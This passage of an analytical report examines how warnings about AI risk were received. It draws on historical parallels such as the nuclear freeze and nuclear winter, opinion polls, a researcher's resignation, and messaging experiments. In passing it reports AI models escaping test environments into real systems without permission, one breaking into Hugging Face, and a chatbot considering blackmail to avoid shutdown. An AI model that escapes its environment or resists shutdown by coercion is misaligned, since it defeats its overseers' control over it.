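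Doctors had advantages as messengers. In Fiske and Dupree's ratings, made three decades later, they were among the few professions seen as both warm and competent. Their expertise covered burns and overwhelmed hospitals, and they did not earn their living from weapons. However, the ratings don't show that doctors changed anyone's mind in 1982. The best evidence of their influence is a 1988 interview in which Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of physicians', scientists' and ecologists' movements. He may have meant it, but he also had good reason to flatter Western peace campaigners.

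The doctors' work fed into a much larger campaign, described in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* by Wittner, a historian sympathetic to it. Peace groups had been asking the US to unilaterally stop making nuclear weapons. In 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, suggested asking both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying them, which she expected most Americans to agree with. The campaign's leaders turned down offers from East Coast peace groups to house it and instead put its headquarters in St Louis, in the middle of the country.

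Local activists took the freeze proposal to organisations they already belonged to, and then to town meetings, city councils and state legislatures. An organiser from western Massachusetts recalled in WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level* that putting the question on the ballot gave them "a marvelous tool for educating people". They held meetings in homes and ran television advertisements. Hundreds of national organisations endorsed the freeze, including 25 trade unions, the American Nurses Association and most large religious bodies.

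The table takes the local votes from Wittner's account and the House of Representatives votes from Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* and NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*.

| Date | Who voted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Towns in western Massachusetts | 59 of 62 in favour |
| March 1982 | Vermont town meetings | 159 of 180 in favour |
| 1982 | House of Representatives | Rejected by two votes |
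| Autumn 1982 | States with a referendum | 9 of 10 in favour |
| May 1983 | House of Representatives | Passed, 278 to 149 |

The 1983 resolution was not binding, and Reagan's supporters amended it so that a freeze would lapse unless arms reductions followed within a set time. The Senate rejected a similar resolution. In December 1982, Congress had refused Reagan's request for immediate production of the MX missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the movement with prompting that refusal, but the votes only delayed the funding.

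Reagan responded with charges much like those that critics later made against effective altruists. He said in late 1982 that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating honest citizens, and that "foreign agents" had helped start the freeze campaign. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it. The accusations didn't noticeably reduce support. Polls in 1983 found an average of 72% in favour of a freeze and 20% against, almost the same as in 1982.

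### Whether the freeze changed policy

Wittner credits the movement and its counterparts abroad with pushing Reagan and his successor into the largest series of nuclear arms agreements in history. Part of this claim is well supported. Reagan's national security adviser told Wittner that the White House had regarded the freeze as a serious political threat and had organised officials from several departments to speak against it. In April 1982, shortly after senators introduced a freeze resolution, Reagan also began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

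The movement's link to the agreements themselves is weaker. Reagan won re-election in 1984 against a party that had adopted the freeze, and the movement was fading by the time he and Gorbachev agreed to remove medium-range missiles from Europe in 1987. Gorbachev's rise to power, the Soviet Union's economic troubles and Reagan's personal dislike of nuclear weapons may all have mattered more than the movement did. It is plausible that the movement made refusing talks politically damaging, and that Gorbachev then made talks worthwhile.

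The freeze is also relevant to the dispute over whether AI safety needs a popular movement, because it shows that a campaign can spread far beyond its founders without losing its central demand. But the freeze's demand fitted into one sentence and stayed the same for years, and Leicht thinks AI policy can't be built around a demand like that.

### The price of Carl Sagan's publicity

Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight after a nuclear war, chill the planet and ruin harvests. The astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues published their calculations in *Science* in December 1983. According to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, Sagan had already announced the result in October in *Parade*, a Sunday supplement that went to more than 10 million Americans. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a hostile article,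 revealed that the organisers of a conference on the subject had hired a public relations agency in April 1983.

In his *Parade* article *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) admitted that nobody knew how large a real nuclear war would be, and argued that the superpowers had far more weapons than they needed to deter each other. Readers therefore got the science and the case for disarmament together. He later proposed cutting the world's arsenals below a threshold he put at 500 to 2,000 warheads.

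Carl Sagan's opponents attacked him personally. The columnist William F. Buckley Jr. called him "so arrogant he might have been confused with, well, me". The physicist Edward Teller, who favoured building more weapons, called him a "propagandizer". The public linked the theory of nuclear winter with Sagan alone, so people's feelings about him influenced how they judged the evidence. Scouras, Ice and Proper add in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) that some officials dismissed the theory because its predictions suited scientists who already opposed nuclear weapons.

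Sagan's critics also had a stake in the debate. Ross (2025) points out in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that the leading sceptics worked at a nuclear weapons laboratory, which stood to gain from the arms build-up Sagan opposed.

Sagan's fame also had benefits. Three of his co-authors worked at a NASA research centre whose director feared angering the Reagan administration, and Sagan persuaded him to drop his objections to the paper. Congress held several hearings and ordered the Pentagon to report on the subject. Sagan's fame probably drew much more attention from lawmakers, but it was not essential for getting it, since an earlier paper about smoke from nuclear fires had led to a congressional hearing in 1982 without such publicity.

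None of this clearly changed nuclear policy. The Pentagon replied that the theory only strengthened the case for preventing war, which it said it was already doing. Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that the nuclear winter theory significantly affected arms reductions. They think government interest faded mainly because the Cold War ended, and treat the mixing of science with politics as one of several lesser causes. Their review did not cover public opinion, so it can't show whether the attacks on Sagan made ordinary people doubt the danger.

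Most later studies predicted cooling that was milder than Sagan's group had predicted but still serious. According to Ross, a National Academies committee concluded in 2025 that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet substantially, but that studies differ on how much soot would get there. Sagan was right that the danger deserved attention, but by tying it so closely to disarmament, he gave opponents of disarmament a reason to dismiss it.

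### How far AI company staff resemble the atomic scientists

AI company staff who warn about AI know the technology from the inside, which was also the atomic scientists' main advantage. They face a similar obstacle, secrecy. *Time* reported that some atomic scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a confrontation, and Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing a fortune by refusing to sign away the right to criticise OpenAI.

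The atomic scientists had less to prove, however. By October 1945, the public knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city. An AI researcher who warns of extinction is describing something that has never happened, and knowing how today's models work does not make anyone an authority on extinction. Unlike the physicists, many AI staff also hold shares in the companies that employ them.

The two groups also have different relationships with their bosses. In 1945 the young scientists publicly opposed General Groves and disagreed with several of their own laboratory directors, so their campaign was hard to mistake for the Army's. In AI, chief executives give some of the same warnings as their staff. If the public distrusts those executives, that distrust may extend to employees unless they visibly want something their employer does not. An engineer who campaigns for a law that the company is fighting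 is much more like the atomic scientists than one who only publishes a probability of doom.

Staff who predict what AI will do to society also risk repeating the mistake that government scientists made in Cumbria. They may know how often a model makes errors in a test but not whether anyone on a hospital night shift will have time to catch them, which a nurse would know. Arguments about existential risk rely on similar judgements about whether governments, armies and companies would notice a dangerous system and switch it off. People who have worked in those institutions may know things that AI researchers don't, and could find mistakes in the warning before the public does.

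## What the public thinks of people who warn about AI

No one seems to have polled the public on whether people who warn about AI are arrogant, insular or self-righteous. Pollsters ask how worried people are about AI, and sometimes whom they trust on the subject, but not what they think of Geoffrey Hinton or Eliezer Yudkowsky. The main AI polls of 2025 and 2026 don't seem to have included questions about effective altruism either, so they can't show how many voters recognised the name when Hegseth and Sankar attacked the movement. The belief that the public sees these people as elitist rests mostly on the impressions of critics and of insiders such as Sherman.

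Surveys about AI scientists, the heads of AI companies and the danger of AI provide indirect evidence of what the public thinks of people who warn about it. None is a good substitute for asking about those people directly. The public may, for example, distrust an AI company's chief executive for reasons that don't apply to Geoffrey Hinton.

### How Americans rate AI scientists

For *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked national samples of US adults to rate AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on the same 13 items. A higher score is more favourable on every item, including those about faults, so a low score for unintended consequences means people think the scientists' work causes them. The table gives some of the average scores out of 5. The ratings of climate scientists come from November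 2023 and the others from February 2025.

| Item | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Superior | 2.70 | 2.75 | 3.05 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

The item labelled "Superior" comes closest to measuring perceived elitism. AI scientists scored slightly below the midpoint of 3, so people lean towards thinking that these scientists feel superior. But the score for scientists in general differed by only 0.05 points, which could easily be due to chance.

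People trust AI scientists much less than scientists in general. A reputation for feeling superior can't explain that gap, because the two groups have nearly the same reputation for it. People think climate scientists feel less superior than scientists in general, yet trust both groups about equally. These are group averages, so an individual who thinks AI scientists feel superior may still trust them less for that reason.

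Walter and colleagues attribute AI scientists' poor ratings mainly to unintended consequences, the item on which AI scientists scored lowest (2.26 in 2024 and 2.33 in 2025, against 2.99 for climate scientists). But in 2025 AI scientists trailed scientists in general by slightly more on trustworthiness (0.59 points) than on unintended consequences (0.52), and by as much on shared values. They trailed by only 0.26 on competence. People seem to doubt AI scientists' intentions more than their ability, which fits the stereotype content model's category of groups seen as capable but cold.

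### Why a low rating can support the warning

The phrase "AI scientists" covers both Hinton and the engineers who train new models at OpenAI. Respondents probably thought more about the people building AI, who far outnumber critics like Hinton. A respondent who rates AI scientists poorly because their work has harmful side effects agrees with Hinton, even though the rating counts against him too.

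In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 U.S. adults, 69.5% at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). About half (51.7%) expected valuable unintended outcomes, so many people must expect both.

A better survey would have separate questions about researchers who build AI and researchers who warn that it could be catastrophic. The two groups would still overlap, since some people, such as Evan Hubinger, do both.

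The public's opinions of AI scientists may also matter less for policy than its opinions of other scientists. In Walter and colleagues' 2025 data, people's political ideology and their ratings of scientists together explained 46% of the variation in support for federal funding of science in general, but only 20% for funding of AI research. The survey didn't ask about regulating AI, which most people who warn about it want, and opinions of scientists might matter more there.

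### The growing gap between Democrats and Republicans

In 2025, liberals rated scientists in general 0.85 points higher than conservatives did, but the gap for AI scientists was 0.28 points, down from 0.48 in 2024. The gap for climate scientists was 1.32 points in 2023. Dror Walter, the lead author, said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI had not become politicised in the US, "at least not yet".

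Later polls suggest that the parties have divided over the danger. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, found a wide gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who were very concerned about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap in September. The table compares the strongest level of worry in each survey.

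| Survey | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | AI's risk to society is in the top two of five levels | 49% | 47% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |

Because the pollsters asked different questions, the table can't show exactly when the parties diverged. But a 21-point gap already existed in March, six months before the Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism, so the campaign didn't create it. The parties differed more in how strongly they worried than in whether they did. In March, 78% of Republicans and 89% of Democrats were at least somewhat concerned about AI.

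YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worried that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026. The share among conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%.

That is mild evidence that attacks on people who warn about AI have not weakened belief in the danger. It is mild because the attacks had only just begun. Republicans in New Hampshire took several months to turn against the CDC in 2020, and a similar change over AI might not show up in polls until 2027.

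### Whom people trust on AI

Pollsters have asked how much the public trusts several kinds of people who speak about AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) describes a Morning Consult poll of 1,501 adults, released on the day of a gala that Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia helped to sponsor. These sponsors sell AI or the chips it runs on, so both polls come from organisations with a possible interest in the results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, comes from a university.

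| Survey | Kind of trust | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | Guidance on AI safety | University AI researchers and international bodies led; one in five people trusted nobody |
| Washington AI Network, May 2026 | Making decisions about AI | Independent scientists 54%, the general public 47%, state governments 41%, Congress 36% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Trust in leaders of AI companies | 24% had a lot or some; 74% had not so much or none |

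Independent scientists came first in the Morning Consult poll, but only seven points ahead of the general public. People who want ordinary citizens to help decide about AI may resent a closed group that decides for them. The word "independent" probably helped the scientists, since it implies that they have no stake in the outcome. A professor who consults for an AI company might have scored much lower.

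In the Morning Consult poll in May, 13% of people trusted the heads of AI companies "a lot" to make decisions about AI, and 34% didn't trust them at all. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 3% trusted the leaders of AI companies a lot and 45% had no trust in them. Trust may not have fallen as much as these figures suggest, because Morning Consult asked about decisions and surveyed people online, whereas Quinnipiac asked about trust in general and usually interviews people by telephone. Either difference could move the figures by several points.

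People who trust AI company leaders differ from the public as a whole. Morning Consult asked people whether they trusted the judgement of an AI company's chief executive or their own member of Congress more on AI regulation. Overall, 34% chose their member of Congress, 26% chose the chief executive and 40% were unsure. Among the 18% who use AI several times a day, 44% chose the chief executive and 34% chose their member of Congress. In the Bryson Gillette survey, people who did badly on a test of their knowledge of what AI can already do were as likely to trust company executives and engineers as to trust researchers at universities or non-profits.

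None of these polls asked about campaigners such as PauseAI. The closest category was "AI researchers at non-profits", who were among the more trusted sources in the Bryson Gillette survey. That category fits staff at Yudkowsky's institute, but few respondents probably had them in mind. The polls also had no category for people who quit an AI company to speak out, an omission that became important in September 2026.

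### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. Coxon was 27 and had worked on training AI models at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Free Press Journal, *Meet Jacob Coxon*). He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). He also wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" the technology could kill everyone before the end of the decade (Overton, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher quits over AI safety fears*).

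Huamani reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and pointed out that "the very people building this technology" admit it could threaten humanity. Coxon expected people to call such warnings advertising and denied that his was a "marketing stunt".

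The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) called his post the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings from within the industry. The public also had other reasons to be nervous. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. In the days after the resignation, Hubinger published his estimate of the chance of extinction, and heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

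Several pollsters then asked Americans about the danger. In the *Politico* poll that Forlini cited, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported the result on 16 September, eight days after Coxon's posts. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) presented the same poll as proof that most people believed what AI leaders had told them. The headline overstates the result, because people who see a moderate risk aren't necessarily terrified. The poll also doesn't prove that respondents believed AI leaders, since they may have reached the same conclusion another way.

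CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. Quinnipiac's September poll found a similar preference. Given four options for what AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

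### Fearing AI and distrusting its leaders

In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). The poll also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

At least 47% of Americans both fear for human survival and distrust the people in charge of the companies. Of every 100 Americans, 73 are concerned about human survival and 74 distrust the leaders. Even if all 27 who are not concerned or gave no answer distrust the leaders, the other 47 must come from the concerned group. The true figure could be as high as 73%.

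Tens of millions of people distrust AI company leaders and still take the danger of AI seriously. If belief in the danger depended on trusting the leaders who warn of it, far fewer people would hold both views.

Quinnipiac's published totals don't show whether people who distrust the leaders are more or less worried than people who trust them, so they don't prove that distrust has no effect. If the two answers were unrelated, about 54% of people would be both distrustful and worried (73% of 74%). A smaller overlap would mean that people who distrust the leaders are less worried, and a larger one would mean that they are more worried. Quinnipiac could settle the matter by publishing the answers to the survival question separately for people who trust the leaders and people who don't.

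Worry about AI and distrust of people who talk about it may go together. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 30% of adults who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects said they trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, compared with one in five adults overall. These very concerned adults may be suspicious of powerful people in general, and so distrust both the technology and everyone who talks about it. People who had never used AI were also especially likely to trust nobody (35%), as were conservatives and people in rural areas (29% each).

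The Quinnipiac result is even weaker evidence about arrogance, since people can distrust AI executives because the executives are rich, because they might destroy jobs, or because Coxon has just accused them of gambling with people's lives. Anyone persuaded by Coxon's warning ought to distrust his former bosses, so distrust of the companies can be a result of believing the warning.

"Concerned" is also a weak word, since a person who thinks AI has a 1% chance of ending humanity might reasonably be somewhat concerned. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents causing harm on their own. Many of the 73% may therefore be thinking of terrorists or governments with powerful tools rather than the uncontrollable machines that worry Yudkowsky.

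### Whether the September warnings changed opinion

The best comparison comes from a question Quinnipiac asked three times. In April 2025, 44% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. The share was 55% in March 2026 and 53% at the end of September. Opinion had clearly soured in the year before Coxon resigned, and by this measure it didn't get worse afterwards.

However, the question is about daily life, and someone could become frightened of extinction without changing their mind about what AI does to their job or their children's homework. Quinnipiac's March release has no question about human survival, so there is no March figure to compare with the 73%. In March, 80% of people were concerned about AI in general, but the difference between 80% and 73% doesn't show that worry fell, because the second question was about a much worse outcome.

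Fear of extinction grew among liberals between 2023 and 2026, according to YouGov. Two data points aren't enough to tell how much of that growth came in September. Even a sudden jump that month would be hard to attribute to Coxon, because the escapes from test environments and the executives' call for a slowdown were also in the news.

An earlier warning, the May 2023 statement on extinction signed by Hinton, Altman and many others, allows a slightly cleaner test. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism, polled Americans about AI before the statement, in April 2023, and after it, on 2 and 3 June. The estimated share of adults who worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects was 71% in April and 68% in June. A randomly chosen June respondent would have had about a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen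 April respondent, only slightly above the 50% expected if worry had not changed.

Those polls measured everyday worry only days after the statement, and many respondents may not have heard of it. Coxon's posts had a far bigger audience. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a single warning, even from famous people, quickly changes how a country feels.

The 2023 polls also show that pollsters can make the public seem more or less afraid of extinction from AI by changing the question. In April, 66% of people described extinction from AI as "not at all likely". In June, Rethink Priorities asked for a percentage chance of extinction by 2100, and only about 13% of people gave zero. Half gave 15% or more, although the most common answer was around 1%. The new question probably explains most of the change, since everyday worry hardly moved.

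### Why some people rejected the 2023 statement

In the June poll, an estimated 59% of people agreed with the sentence about extinction and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* then looked for the reasons. (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement.) The researchers recruited 1,101 new respondents online and asked them to explain their answers in their own words. They sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed into themes, and an explanation could fit more than one.

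| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

The themes do not include dislike of the people who signed. The researchers recorded a theme that only two people mentioned, that AI has no physical body, so they would probably also have recorded it if a noticeable number had called the signatories arrogant or self-interested. People who rejected the warning mostly disputed its claims.

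But respondents judged a sentence, and Rethink Priorities doesn't report showing them who had signed it. Many may not have known that the signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and those who didn't know could hardly have objected to them. People also don't always know why they disagree with something, so a respondent who distrusts Silicon Valley might sincerely write that climate change is more urgent.

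Some resentment of the messengers could also lie behind the most common objection, that other problems matter more. Respondents younger than the median were much more likely than older ones to raise it (43.3% compared with 27.8%), and climate change came up often. Some respondents may have felt, as AI ethics researchers did, that others were telling them their cause came second. The written answers can't show how many felt that way. Researchers could find out by showing one group a sentence without names and showing other groups the same sentence signed by professors, by chief executives or by people who have resigned from AI companies.

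## Which communication choices helped or hurt warnings about AI

No published experiment seems to have shown people the same warning about AI catastrophe attributed to different speakers. Campaigners have had to choose their speakers without that evidence, and to decide how certain to sound, which harms to mention first and whom to campaign with. They have mostly counted signatures and views, which don't measure trust in the message. A few studies measured concern about AI, ranging from preregistered experiments with thousands of people to a survey of one evening's audience.

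### Scientists, journalists and chief executives

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) comes closest to a randomised test of messengers, though it concerns AI's environmental effects rather than extinction. The study divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four read a short text about AI and the environment, either positive or negative, from either a scientist or a news outlet. The fifth read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from -100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

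The negative text lowered ratings by 28.4 points when it came from the scientist and by 30.4 when it came from the news outlet. The positive text raised them by about 20 points with either messenger. The messenger made a significant difference to only one outcome in the study, how much people wanted a fridge with AI in it. With so many comparisons, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The content evidently mattered far more than its source. But the news outlet was reporting what scientists had found, so scientists were the original source in both versions. And unlike many people who warn about AI, neither messenger had an obvious stake in the matter.

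Citing chief executives seems to divide audiences. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to rate a script as they listened. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced their warnings with the story of the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and Engagious reports a sizeable persuasive effect.

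That is a useful hint, but the firm published no figures, and it also changed the script in other ways between rounds, such as admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from removing the executives. The story is also risky as a campaign message, because a speaker who says the model "escaped" without mentioning that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards may look dishonest once a listener finds out.

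Telling readers that experts are worried may raise concern about as much as giving them arguments. In a small pilot study reported in *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave each of 100 people one of four texts. One reported that experts were worried, two explained why AI might be dangerous, and the last told a story about humans gradually losing control. Of all the readers, 79% said they had become more concerned. The story had the largest average effect and the expert text came second, but the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. The study had no control group, and a fifth of the participants were Wilson's friends and family. Wilson also asked participants outright whether the reading had changed their minds, which could encourage them to say yes out of politeness.

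### Three public statements

Since 2023, campaigners have published three prominent statements about the dangers of advanced AI that differ greatly in length and in what they ask for. The table's source for the letter and both signature totals is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), and its source for the newest statement is Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026).

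| Statement | Length | Demand | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Nearly 600 words | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and set up regulators, audits and liability | 31,810 people, including AI experts and executives |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | 22 words | Treat the risk as a global priority | Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
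| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | 30 words | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | 134,015 people, including scientists, clergy and politicians of both parties |

The pause letter gave readers the most to disagree with. It raised propaganda, job losses and "nonhuman minds" in a single paragraph, and signing it meant endorsing a pause of a specific length. It also said that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions, which critics of elites might have liked. The letter did not bring about a pause. A year later, Aguirre (2024) credited it in *The Pause Letter* with starting a global debate, but he helped found the institute that wrote it.

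The extinction statement proposed no remedy, so people who disagreed about remedies could all sign it. That is presumably why three chief executives of competing companies did. Their names gave the statement authority, but also made it easier to call the warning an advertisement. Harvard undergraduates were less likely than the public to agree with the statement, although they belong to the class people usually have in mind when they call AI safety elitist. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite a July 2023 poll in which 70% of US voters agreed with it and a 2024 survey in which only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did.

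Some of the press reacted badly. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial from that summer, which called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and described "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk as unconstructive. A week later *The Washington Post* reported that elite universities such as Stanford had become fixated on an AI apocalypse, and quoted critics who said the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". So by the middle of 2023 journalists had linked the warning with a privileged circle, although nobody measured whether their readers came to share that view.

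The 2025 statement answers the charge of insularity better than the other two because it makes public support a condition of developing superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls its signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They include Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and the Pope's adviser on AI. But the list could still look elite. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led its headline with Prince Harry, and other prominent signatories included Richard Branson and five Nobel laureates.

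The institute also overstated its poll results. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but the poll had found only that 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Some of the other 95% may have had no opinion. Tegmark could have made a strong case by accurately quoting another result from the same poll, in which 64% wanted developers to wait until scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe.

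It is doubtful that any of these statements changed public behaviour. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after both 2023 statements. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported that teenagers had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Everyday worry about AI also barely changed in the days after the extinction statement.

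Defenders can reply that the statements were partly aimed at governments. Wilson credits the pause letter with making it respectable to discuss AI risk, and points to the UK's AI summit and President Biden's executive order later that year. The letter may have helped, but governments would probably have taken an interest in AI anyway, since ChatGPT had appeared only four months before it.

### Stark predictions of extinction

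Yudkowsky's 2023 prediction in *Time* that everyone would die drew John Sherman into AI safety. Such language can evidently persuade a reader to get involved, but one case doesn't show how many others it put off.

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is just as blunt. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* did not test the title, but it argues that a message this stark catches people's attention and then makes most of them dismiss it. It bases this on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death defend themselves by minimising the threat and clinging to their existing beliefs. The paper adds that people already in AI safety are unusually able to face such messages, so they are bad judges of how others will react.

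The best evidence on how an audience responds to the book's argument comes from a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising common objections, and the audience asked questions at the end. Before and after the event, attendees estimated, in an anonymous survey, the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

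Among the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose from ranges as wide as 20 points and the median could only jump from one range to another. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Newcomers changed their estimates the most, as shown in the table, which leaves out one person who had never heard the arguments before.

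| How much people had heard about the risk | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 |

The share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority also rose, from 73% to 85%. People became more confident in their estimates too, and newcomers' confidence rose the most.

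The event had no control group, and its audience was not typical. People who attend an event about a book with that title are already interested, and their median estimate beforehand was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey with a similar question. Some may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to Soares, who was also a co-author of the study. Another 40 people filled in the first survey but could not be matched to a second, and they would include anyone who disliked Soares and left early.

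It also isn't clear that starkness persuaded the audience. They heard a frightening thesis and then half an hour of objections, and in other fields sceptical readers have trusted balanced messages more than one-sided ones. The survey covered the danger but not the speaker, so attendees could have raised their estimates while thinking Soares arrogant. The event does show that an extreme claim need not drive away curious people if they can see somebody challenge it.

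AI experts are harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* randomly assigned them to read one of four texts: an argument by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy; or an ordinary news story that did not mention existential risk. None of the texts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount, and only 87 of the 111 participants got past the reading. Participants rated Russell's argument the most plausible, which might be because of his standing, his calmer tone or the strength of his argument. One participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

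### Paying video creators

Campaigners have started paying popular video makers to reach people outside academia. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026 received just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator received 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's science programme *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, which Akshyae Singh founded, supports experienced creators for eight weeks if 60% of what they publish in that time is about AI's effects on society.

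This clearly gets attention. But a view may last only a few seconds, and ControlAI's figures don't show whether viewers believed the message or thought better of the people behind it. Green told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", although he takes the other side seriously. His candour makes it hard to call him a mouthpiece, but it also shows that ControlAI relied on people's trust in someone who doubts its central claim.

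Viewers who learn about the payments may become suspicious, for the reason Leicht gave when he warned about astroturf. A sponsored creator plainly has a motive for talking about AI, whereas a neighbour who brings it up seems to have none. The investor Marc Andreessen has already dismissed efforts to publicise AI risk as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money", according to Transformer. Sponsors could at least make the complaint about dark money harder to sustain by publishing what they pay and whether they approve scripts.

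Video platforms also reward alarming titles. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until Spartz found a detail deep in Anthropic's paper that let him replace "blackmail" with "murder" in the title. It then reached 10 million views. Many of those viewers were probably hearing of the experiment for the first time, and any who later read the paper may feel that Spartz oversold it.

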